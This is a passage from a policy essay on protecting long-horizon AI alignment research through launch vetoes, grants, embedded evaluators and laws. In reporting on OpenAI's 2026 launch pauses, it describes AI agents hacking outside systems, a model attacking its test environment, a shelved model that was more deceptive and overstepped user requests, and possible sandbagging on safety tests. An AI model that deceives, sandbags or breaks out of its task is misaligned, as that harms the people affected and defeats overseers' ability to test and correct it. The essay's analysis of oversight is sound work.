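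The comparison with auditing has limits. An auditor tests accounts against detailed standards and gives an opinion every year, but there is no agreed standard for how much alignment research is enough. The sums are also much larger. Five percent of Anthropic's compute in the second quarter of 2026 would have cost $280 million, and a committee with an unlimited claim on compute could end up running the company's strategy. A cap would prevent that, as would restricting the committee to a range the full board had approved.

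A company could start with its existing audit committee. Dean and Larsen want financial reports to include verified compute figures. If those figures had a separate line for long-horizon research, the company could ask the committee to oversee them, using its existing advisers and complaints procedure. The committee could then tell the board whether the programme had received its minimum, though the directors would still have to set that minimum.

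## Power to stop a launch and what it leaves unprotected

A launch veto is the right to delay or stop the release of a model. A board can use one even if it cannot follow every transfer of chips, because a launch is visible and managers cannot easily split it into pieces too small for directors to notice. Several AI companies have created bodies that appear to hold a launch veto, and in September 2026 OpenAI gave up a planned release on safety grounds. But a launch veto gives its holder no say in how many people and chips long-horizon alignment research receives.

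### From advice to a right to stop

Launch reviewers differ in how much power they have when managers disagree with them. Managers can ignore a reviewer who only advises. If they have a duty to consult the reviewer, they must hear the reviewer before deciding. Only the rights to delay and to stop a launch are vetoes. A reviewer with a right to delay can hold a model back until the company meets some condition, such as another round of tests, while one with a right to stop can keep it off the market for as long as the objection lasts.

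OpenAI has bodies at both ends of this scale. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several departments, oversees the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks. The group reviews the evidence on each frontier model and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was a member, and at first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. That September, OpenAI made it independent of management and gave it authority, along with the board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The terms agreed with the attorneys general in October 2025 let the committee halt a release.

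Within 17 months, the committee has therefore gone from giving advice to having the right to stop a launch, but it is hard to tell whether it has used that right. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), the committee has the final say on new models, and Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's safety incidents. The committee also depends on briefings from the managers it may have to overrule.

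At Google DeepMind, one council reviews projects against the company's AI principles and another, led by co-founder Shane Legg, focuses on extreme risks. DeepMind has described their role as review and advice. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in 2024, its responsible scaling officer and chief executive decided together whether to release a model, then told the board and the trust. Jared Kaplan, who became the responsible scaling officer that year, was also the company's chief science officer, so the person checking the launch had helped build the model.

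OpenAI and Microsoft share a Deployment Safety Board that is meant to approve models before release, though it is unclear whether the board is still active.

| Body | Members | Strongest publicly known power over a launch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI managers | Advice |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Google and DeepMind staff | Review and advice |
| Deployment Safety Board | OpenAI and Microsoft representatives | Approval before release |
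| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer | One executive | Joint decision with the chief executive |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation | Right to stop |

Companies' published policies often leave these powers vague. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 safety frameworks they scored used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

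### Launches under pressure

The requirement for Deployment Safety Board approval did not prevent an early test of GPT-4 in India. In June 2024, The New York Times reported that, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine there in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that Bing had run small trials with an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand, though it approved them later.

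Microsoft may have thought a small trial too minor to need a review, but a veto is of little use if the company chooses which cases to submit.

Even when a company consults reviewers, it may give them too little time. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date in May. Staff had received invitations to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model had passed. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. GPT-4o may well have been safe enough to release, but testers will find fewer reasons to object in a week than in two months, and objecting is harder once the company has fixed a date.

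Anthropic had promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its safety measures, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. In February 2026 it openly dropped the commitment to do this alone, arguing that the world could end up less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on. Time magazine reported that it kept a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

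Anthropic's argument is reasonable if a less careful rival would take its place. But a promise to pause is most useful when rivals are close, and the narrower version no longer applies then. Anthropic's own leaders also judge whether the conditions for a pause are met. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk against competitors could let a whole industry lower its standards.

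Anthropic could still pause after the change. On 14 August 2026 it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Less than three weeks later it had paused some training after its agents hacked into outside systems (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). A company can always pause when its managers want to, but the abandoned promise was meant for occasions when they do not.

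### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the training the company paused in the summer of 2026. Immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold longer, until 28 August, when it restarted the run under new security rules but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

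Part of this followed from a written rule. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, whatever the company plans to do with it. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical capability for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company later confirmed the rating, strengthened the safeguards and released the model on 3 September. The delay to Astra's development and release lasted less than four weeks.

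The pause came at an awkward time for OpenAI. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that the company's second-quarter revenue had risen 18% to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion and some investors were disappointed. Altman said the pause would affect later releases. Fortune (2026) noted that work on customer products continued, so the company did not give up its current income. Some online commentators doubted that safety was the reason, because outsiders cannot easily distinguish a pause for safety from a training run that has gone badly.

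OpenAI made a clearer sacrifice in September, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* that the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model was more deceptive than its predecessors and more likely to exceed what users had asked it to do. In *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Kobie (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on how hard it is to keep a model within its task without making it lazy.

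OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, since an agent that hides what it has done is a poor product. A harder test of the power to stop a launch would be a model that customers loved and only the alignment researchers distrusted. It is unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee or OpenAI's managers made the decision. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives the company credit but objects that a private business should not be deciding alone whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

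Some of the power to stop work at OpenAI now belongs to people far below the board. When the company's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A committee of directors could not act that quickly. This power covers training, testing and use after release, but it applies only to the behaviour of a model that already exists.

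### Evidence about one model, and research that takes years

People deciding whether to release a model need evidence about that model and its safeguards. OpenAI set traps in its hardest cybersecurity tasks to see whether Astra would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests simulating the benchmark environment, while Astra never did. OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with the model, also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

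OpenAI could collect such evidence in weeks because it had the model to test. A long-horizon team has no such model and may need to keep the same people and chips for years before it has a usable method. The refusals of compute requests that Kahn reported were not launch decisions, so even an absolute veto over launches would not have reversed any of them.

Stopping a launch also gives the research no resources. After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's managers could assign the chips set aside for it to another product or to training its successor. A company could obey every veto and still cut its long-horizon team from 100 people to 20. The right to stop a launch does not include the right to keep a team together. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, which it had described as working to keep its systems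 safe and aligned with human values, and gave the members other roles.

Eventually a lack of research also weakens the veto, because reviewers can object only to dangers that their tests reveal. A model may "sandbag", or deliberately perform badly on a test. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card for Astra that if the model tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", according to Transformer. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already sandbagging on safety tasks it disliked. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that testing before release had become harder in general, because models more often distinguish tests from real use.

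Better tests depend on earlier research. OpenAI attributes Astra's improved alignment to "several long-running alignment workstreams", covering both the early stages of training and how it graded the model's work later. If managers had cut back those projects two years before, the company might have had a less aligned model and a longer delay. But managers who cut such research now may not see the consequences until several launches later, and a veto over the next model gives them little reason to worry about those consequences.

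### How a veto can take researchers away

A strict launch review needs many people who understand alignment, and the long-horizon team is an obvious source. Suppose a company has 40 long-horizon researchers and launches a model every three months. Its safety committee will not approve a release without detailed evidence of alignment. The testing team is too small to produce that evidence, so managers borrow 20 of the researchers for four weeks before each launch.

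Over a year, the four launches take 320 weeks of researchers' time. If each researcher works 48 weeks a year, the team has 1,920 weeks in total, so it loses a sixth of them. If each of the 20 people moved to a launch also needs two weeks afterward to get back into an abandoned project, the loss rises to 480 weeks, or a quarter. Then one model fails its tests, and the committee delays its launch while the same 20 people spend six more weeks on it, which raises the loss to 600 weeks, or 31%.

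The committee did its job at every launch, but the more careful it was, the less long-term research the company did. The company's headcount and safety budget would stay the same.

Incidents can pull researchers away in the same way. Tomek Korbak had been working at OpenAI on why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. He also became the main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Mikita Balesni, who studied misalignment, was involved in the investigation too. They count this work among their proudest achievements at OpenAI, and a real case of agents escaping control probably taught them things that no planned experiment would have. Some diversion of this kind is worthwhile, but it becomes a problem if emergencies keep coming.

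A company can limit the damage by giving launch testing its own staff and capping how many weeks a year researchers on long-horizon projects can spend on it. If a review needs more staff time than this allows, the launch should wait. The committee could insist on this, since it can withhold approval until the testing team is large enough.

Managers can also protect research during a stop. When OpenAI moved its paused work on Astra to more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment work. This will have helped researchers who needed the model, although OpenAI has not said how much of that work was long-term.

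### How a veto can create demand for research

A veto can also give managers a reason to value long-term research if the company needs the results to launch. Suppose a company expects to finish a much more capable model in 18 months. Its safety committee announces now that it will not approve the model until researchers can reliably catch sandbagging. To test this, a separate team will secretly train some models to sandbag, and the researchers must identify at least 95% of them.

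At its present size, the research programme would need 30 months to develop such a method, so the finished model would sit unused for a year. If each month of delay costs $500 million in profit, the company would lose $6 billion. With another $600 million for chips and staff, the researchers could finish in 20 months, which would cut the delay to two months and the loss to $1 billion. The $600 million would prevent $5 billion in lost profit, so even a manager who cares only about revenue should approve it.

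The condition does not have to be completely rigid. If managers think there is an 80% chance that the committee will give in when the model is ready, the extra research still saves $1 billion on average, which is more than it costs. At 90%, it saves only $500 million, so managers do better to wait and press for an exception. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 gives managers reason to put that chance quite high, since a developer's leaders can reconsider a safety condition as rivals get closer.

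The example also depends on the committee announcing its condition early. Had it waited until a month before the launch, the company could not have produced the method in time, however much it spent, and would have had to accept a long delay or ask for a waiver. The example also assumes that more money speeds up the research, which is often untrue of theory. And managers will want the cheapest way to pass the test, so researchers might learn to detect models that the other team had trained to sandbag but not ones that had started sandbagging on their own.

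Existing safety frameworks contain few such conditions. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' measures against losing control of AI were "vastly underdeveloped", and that most companies described open research questions instead of specifying safeguards. A policy that today's methods can already satisfy creates no demand for better ones.

OpenAI moved some way towards such a condition in August 2026. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and is devoting more compute to understanding how its systems reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This could support interpretability research that remains useful for many generations of models. However, OpenAI has not publicly named an alignment problem that researchers must solve before it releases a future model.

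The Safety and Security Committee is best placed to set such a condition. Christiano, who joined it in September, has the expertise to judge whether a proposed test is hard enough and achievable. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify. If the committee published its condition and the test results, outsiders could see whether OpenAI had met the condition or the committee had waived it.

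## Outside grants to researchers inside companies, and the outside alternative

An outside funder can pay for alignment research that a company's managers would cut or never start. But researchers inside a company still depend on it for chips, models and permission to publish, and the company may respond to a grant by spending less of its own money. Partly for these reasons, most outside funders support researchers outside these companies, who have more freedom but often cannot use the newest models.

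### Ways to fund research inside a company

| Form of support | What the funder provides | How the company could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant to the company | Money for safety research or general use | Cut its own safety spending |
| Named post | One researcher's salary for several years | Give the researcher other duties or too few chips |
| Donated compute | Chips or cloud credits for a particular project | Refuse to run its newest models on them |
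| Secondment | A researcher whom a university or nonprofit still employs | Restrict or end the researcher's access |
| Joint project | Outside staff who work with the company's own | Delay publication or decline the next project |

A secondment protects the researcher best, because the company does not employ them and so cannot reassign them. If the company ends the secondment, the researcher's own employer keeps paying their salary.

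Paying salaries would not have helped Superalignment, because the team lacked compute. A funder would have needed a contract reserving some for the team, and a company short of compute may not want to sell any.

Ownership and confidentiality also complicate these grants. Companies usually own what their employees invent, but a charity funds alignment research so that everyone can use it. A contract could let the company remove security-sensitive details but not block publication of the rest. Before publication, the funder may also struggle to judge whether a project deserves more money, because many of the experts it would consult work for the company's rivals.

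AI companies can usually afford to fund long-term alignment research themselves. A $10 million grant would have covered about four hours of Anthropic's compute spending in the second quarter of 2026. A charity might reasonably conclude that its money would do more good elsewhere.

Grants to individual alignment researchers employed by AI companies appear to be very rare, with no well-known example. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited people in industry to apply to its *Request for proposals* on AI governance. The funder was open to restricted grants for projects inside for-profit companies but expected them to be "somewhat rare, for logistical reasons". In 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical work through another *Request for Proposals*, which listed academic laboratories and research nonprofits but had no category for teams inside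 AI companies.

### When a grant replaces the company's own money

How much extra research a grant funds depends on what the company would have spent without it. Suppose a company plans to spend 100 on safety research and a charity gives it 20 for the same purpose. If the company then cuts its own contribution by 15, total spending is 105, so the grant has added only 5. The other 15 in effect pays for whatever the company does with its savings, such as developing a product. The company can still truthfully report that it spent the whole grant on safety research.

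The charity could require the company to keep spending 100 of its own money, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company really planned to spend 100, and a fixed minimum soon becomes too low at a fast-growing company. If the company would otherwise have raised its safety budget to 200 the next year, it could still spend only 100 and keep the grant.

Projects that managers have already refused are a safer choice for outside grants. Superalignment's rejected requests for compute would have qualified. But if such grants became routine, managers might start refusing good proposals so that a charity would pay for them.

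### Open Philanthropy's board seat at OpenAI

The main precedent is a grant of $30 million over three years that Open Philanthropy recommended to OpenAI in March 2017. OpenAI, then still purely a nonprofit, had asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked (Open Philanthropy, 2017). In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with another board member.

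Open Philanthropy expected to achieve more through this partnership than through the money. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that only worked on reducing risks. It also found it hard to plan a decade ahead, and preferred being close enough to react to betting on one line of research. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and encourage alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done".

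A board seat was a sensible response to concerns about additionality. If Open Philanthropy had paid only for safety research, OpenAI could have moved its own safety money elsewhere, whereas a director could ask how OpenAI was dividing all its resources. But the announcement mentioned no minimum for alignment, and most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI.

The funder and the recipient also had close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships and, before deciding, consulted other safety organisations and AI laboratories.

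Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if the money from Open Philanthropy's grant meant little to OpenAI, OpenAI's real gain was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

Later critics worried that the money had helped OpenAI speed up a dangerous race. In the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant who had reviewed messages from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky was effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant. This person thought it would probably have raised its next round sooner or taken larger gifts from its other donors. Another participant replied that luck matters in this kind of research, so extra money buys extra attempts at an impressive model. If the first account is right, the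 grant mostly gave OpenAI more time before it needed investors.

The first participant also said that a director's influence is hard to establish, and that Karnofsky made space for safety concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to think about them. Karnofsky later defended the grant in an interview, largely on the grounds that it had given Open Philanthropy a part in OpenAI's early decisions. That may have been valuable, but the board seat lasted only a few years and ended before OpenAI made its compute pledge in 2023. Open Philanthropy's more recent rules limit general support to nonprofits, so it could not make the same grant to OpenAI's business.

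### Company money for outside researchers

AI companies also pay for alignment research elsewhere. In 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, offered $10 million to university laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers. Most awards under OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* were to be between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half of it for compute and research costs. According to a comment on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, at least half of the money came from Schmidt's philanthropy, so OpenAI probably paid $5 million or less. OpenAI disbanded its own Superalignment team in May 2024, but it could not reassign university researchers already working on these grants.

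The Alignment Project puts a government body between the companies and the researchers. The UK AI Security Institute launched the fund in July 2025 with more than £15 million from backers including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and OpenAI's £5.6 million was about a fifth of the £27 million total. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and chose 60, for an average of about £450,000 each. In one project, economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could help control advanced AI, and they can do much of that work without a frontier model.

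OpenAI says its contribution does not influence which projects are selected and lets the fund support more projects that reviewers had already vetted. If so, much of the money probably adds to total funding, provided other backers did not give less as a result.

The institute planned to open another round in summer 2026. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the institute has since closed applications and considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers planning several years of work therefore cannot rely on the fund to renew their support.

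### Resolution's $160 million

In May 2026, researchers from the UK institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus founded a nonprofit called Resolution, according to Built In Charlotte's *Resolution*. Coefficient Giving has since granted it $160 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's total. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and need for compute. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

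Resolution plans to use AI to speed up alignment theory and to run small and medium-sized experiments, but it doesn't plan any large training runs. Like SSI, it has no products to draw its staff away from research. It pays much more than nonprofits and universities usually do, though it won't match the equity that frontier companies offer.

Resolution's $160 million grant is very large for theory but small beside the companies' budgets. Anthropic spent that much on compute about every two and a half days in the second quarter of 2026. By the earlier estimate, its safety research used $23 million to $31 million of compute in one July week, so the grant would have paid for five to seven weeks of compute at that rate.

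Some of Resolution's work would have happened anyway, because its founders would probably have continued alignment research in their previous jobs, though with less money. Even so, outside grants may fund more new research than grants to companies. Suppose 16 of every 20 given to an outside group funds research that would not otherwise happen, compared with the 5 of 20 in the earlier example. Research inside a company would then have to be more than 3.2 times as valuable per unit of spending to justify the grant. An experiment that needs an unreleased model might meet that standard, but a mathematical proof almost certainly would not.

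Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, so a decision not to renew could end most of its work. Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources later, and expects philanthropy to grow through the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's listing.

### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

The finances of AI companies still affect outside alignment research. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a forecast by Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The forecast assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, which OpenAI has not yet done.

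Coefficient Giving also has AI investments. It has promised some of the future proceeds to a malaria charity, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that other major safety donors are heavily exposed to AI too, and asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value. One commenter suggested that safety funding might also matter less in that case.

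A boom could help outside researchers just when those inside companies are under most pressure, because donors would be rich at the same time as companies most wanted their chips for products. But the money may arrive late. According to 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*, much of it could take years to spend because there are too few grantmakers. Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours.

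Donors with AI investments also have a conflict of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support supposedly independent evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about this arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell.

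This objection is strongest when an evaluator declares a company safe, because readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement. Other researchers can check a published proof or experiment, whoever paid for it. But donors also choose which questions to fund, and a donor with a large stake in AI might avoid funding research that could strengthen the case for stopping AI development.

### Access to models and chips

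OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often struggle to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly works against its developers. To find out when a model started scheming, researchers also need versions saved earlier in training.

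In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* interprets this access as including internal systems, staff and documents, and recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The more than 100 signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) also want evaluators to keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on their findings.

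In November, OpenAI named its first four partners in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at the company, examining whether its models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. They may publicly explain the limits on their work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

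These pilots resemble secondments, but they appear much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that they fall short of the promise but welcomes them because nobody forced OpenAI to let the evaluators in.

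Working this closely with a company can produce useful research. In earlier joint projects, Apollo and OpenAI tested training meant to prevent scheming and studied how models behave when they know someone is evaluating them. But the new pilots are short and are meant to assess OpenAI's present models and practices. Apollo's six people will contribute two person-years in total. A team comparing ways to supervise three successive generations of models would have to renegotiate access several times.

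Open-weight models, which developers publish for others to run and retrain, are a more dependable alternative because the developer cannot take back copies that researchers already have. Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on such models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, August 2026). Researchers can use open-weight models to test whether a method works at all, but not whether it still works on a more capable model that a company keeps private.

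A longer secondment could give researchers access to private models while an outside employer paid them. For example, Coefficient Giving could pay ten Resolution researchers to work at OpenAI for three years. Their contract could guarantee a fixed amount of compute, access to each new model during training, and the right to publish after a 60-day security review. If OpenAI ended the arrangement early, the researchers would keep their jobs and could continue any work that didn't need its models. OpenAI would probably welcome ten researchers it did not have to pay. But like any other promise of compute, the contract would need to make the company pay for chips it withdrew.

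## Legal requirements to fund or staff safety research

A contract protects alignment researchers only if an AI company agrees to sign it. A law could bind every large developer, and no chief executive could cancel it. Lawmakers could choose among four kinds of rule:

- a minimum share of spending or compute for safety research
- a duty to give safety staff adequate resources
- a duty to publish a safety plan
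- a levy on AI companies that pays for research elsewhere

As of December 2026, California requires safety plans, and a similar New York law is about to take effect. The EU's rule about resources is part of a voluntary code. Requirements to devote a minimum share of resources to safety research, or to pay a levy to fund it, are still only proposals.

### What the EU, California and New York require

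According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate those models, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A company can do all this for its current models without studying how to supervise much more capable ones.

Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice or by other methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's powers to demand information or recall models were due to start on 2 August 2026.

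The code comes closest to a staffing rule. Under Commitment 8, a company assigns responsibility for systemic risk and gives the people responsible appropriate resources, including staff, money and compute. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model policy based mainly on the code, includes a corresponding section called "Allocation of appropriate resources". The code doesn't specify how much is appropriate, and the resources go to people who manage systemic risk. That clearly includes staff who test the next model, but probably not a researcher working on how to supervise systems several generations away, unless the company gives that person a formal part in managing the risk.

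The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also includes a recital about encouraging companies to "advance the state of the art in AI safety and security", which explains the code's aims without creating a duty. A more useful passage requires companies to estimate when their models will reach a higher tier of risk and to describe in general terms the safeguards each tier would need. If a company expected to reach a tier in 18 months and nobody yet knew how to build the safeguards, a regulator could ask what research the company was funding, but the passage wouldn't require it to fund any particular amount.

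California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing the risks of their frontier models (California Legislature). An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

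The word "implement" could still help alignment researchers, because the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a company that breaks its own framework. A promise in that framework to devote 5% of research compute to long-horizon alignment would have more legal force than OpenAI's 2023 pledge. But the company could later publish a weaker framework with a justification, and the maximum penalty per violation equals only what Anthropic spent on compute in about 23 minutes in the second quarter of 2026.

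SB 53 also calls for a public computing cluster, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The cluster might help outside alignment researchers, but the law does not require AI companies to pay for it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It also relies on published safety plans and incident reports, and sets no minimum for research. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would make developers submit advanced systems to a government testing programme, which would create work for people who test finished models, but only indirectly for anyone else.

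### Proposals for minimum shares and caps

Proposals for a safety minimum use different totals, so their percentages are hard to compare.

Gan notes that in 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% in July 2026 was far too low by that standard, although its figure measured compute, not the whole budget. "Ethical use" is also broad, so a company could spend much of the third on worthwhile work on bias, privacy and misuse, and little on supervising future systems.

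The AI Futures Project would eventually require companies to use at least 70% of all their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The main purpose is to slow AI development, but the safety minimum could take effect before the other limits, starting at about 5%. The group recommends trying out a safety minimum of 5% to 20% now.

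It also considers limiting each company's monthly risk of causing an existential catastrophe, as estimated by independent assessors. The group thinks this would be the best system if governments could run it well. But it concedes that such a limit "may not adequately incentivize long-run safety research", because a company can keep this month's risk low without preparing for later models.

Dean and Larsen would cap capability research instead. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Companies would still choose how to use the freed compute. In their illustration, an imaginary company cuts capability work from 66% of its compute to 20%. Of the 46 percentage points this frees, 32 go to customers, 7 to classifiers that check for misuse, and 7 to research that does little for capabilities.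 Long-horizon alignment gets some part of the last 7 points.

A fourth proposal ties the minimum to what AI can do. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the pseudonymous writer ptd (2026) calls for commitments to spend 25% of compute on safety by the time AI reaches 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. ptd bases the 25% on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a plant's capital costs. ptd admits that 25% is "obviously, not enough" but thinks companies might accept it, which would set a precedent.

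The trigger for the minimum may be a bigger weakness than the percentage, because it could come too late. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and ptd assumes, very roughly, that danger doubles every five points. On that assumption, models would be about 150 times as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra by the time the minimum applied in full. Research that takes years would have to start well before then.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

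In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He had opposed earlier calls for a pause because he did not see what researchers would do with the extra time. He wrote that today's models are an "almost endless gold mine" for studying how alignment succeeds and fails. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

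Amodei's plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

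The five do not include a minimum level of safety research. This is a little surprising, because Amodei's case for slowing down depends on using the time for alignment. A company that had to wait a year before training its next model could move the idle researchers to product work. Embedded evaluators might notice, but they could object only if the company had promised to use those researchers differently.

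In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that a year or two would be enough, even if companies used it well. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which would require an international agreement because the US does not lead China by that much. If he is right, the case for protecting slow research is stronger, because researchers would have time to finish it.

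### Gan's model of a safety minimum

Gan uses a model to study how much a larger safety share would reduce the risk, when a company should use the extra compute, and who should give it up. The model covers one company from when AI can fully automate software engineering until AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. Capability research gets 50% of the compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%.

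Capability grows faster when the company uses more compute for capability research, but with diminishing returns:

pace = φ × √(x × K)

Here K is the company's total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ measures how much AI speeds up the research, which rises tenfold over the period. Halving x cuts the pace at any given date and level of capability by 29%. This delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months, because total compute doubles every six months and the slower company reaches the later stages with more chips.

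Safety knowledge, S, grows at a rate that depends on safety's share of compute, s:

learning per month = σ × (½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%))

The constant σ is the amount learned in a month at a 5% share. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company learns something from studying the models it already runs. Doubling s from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth.

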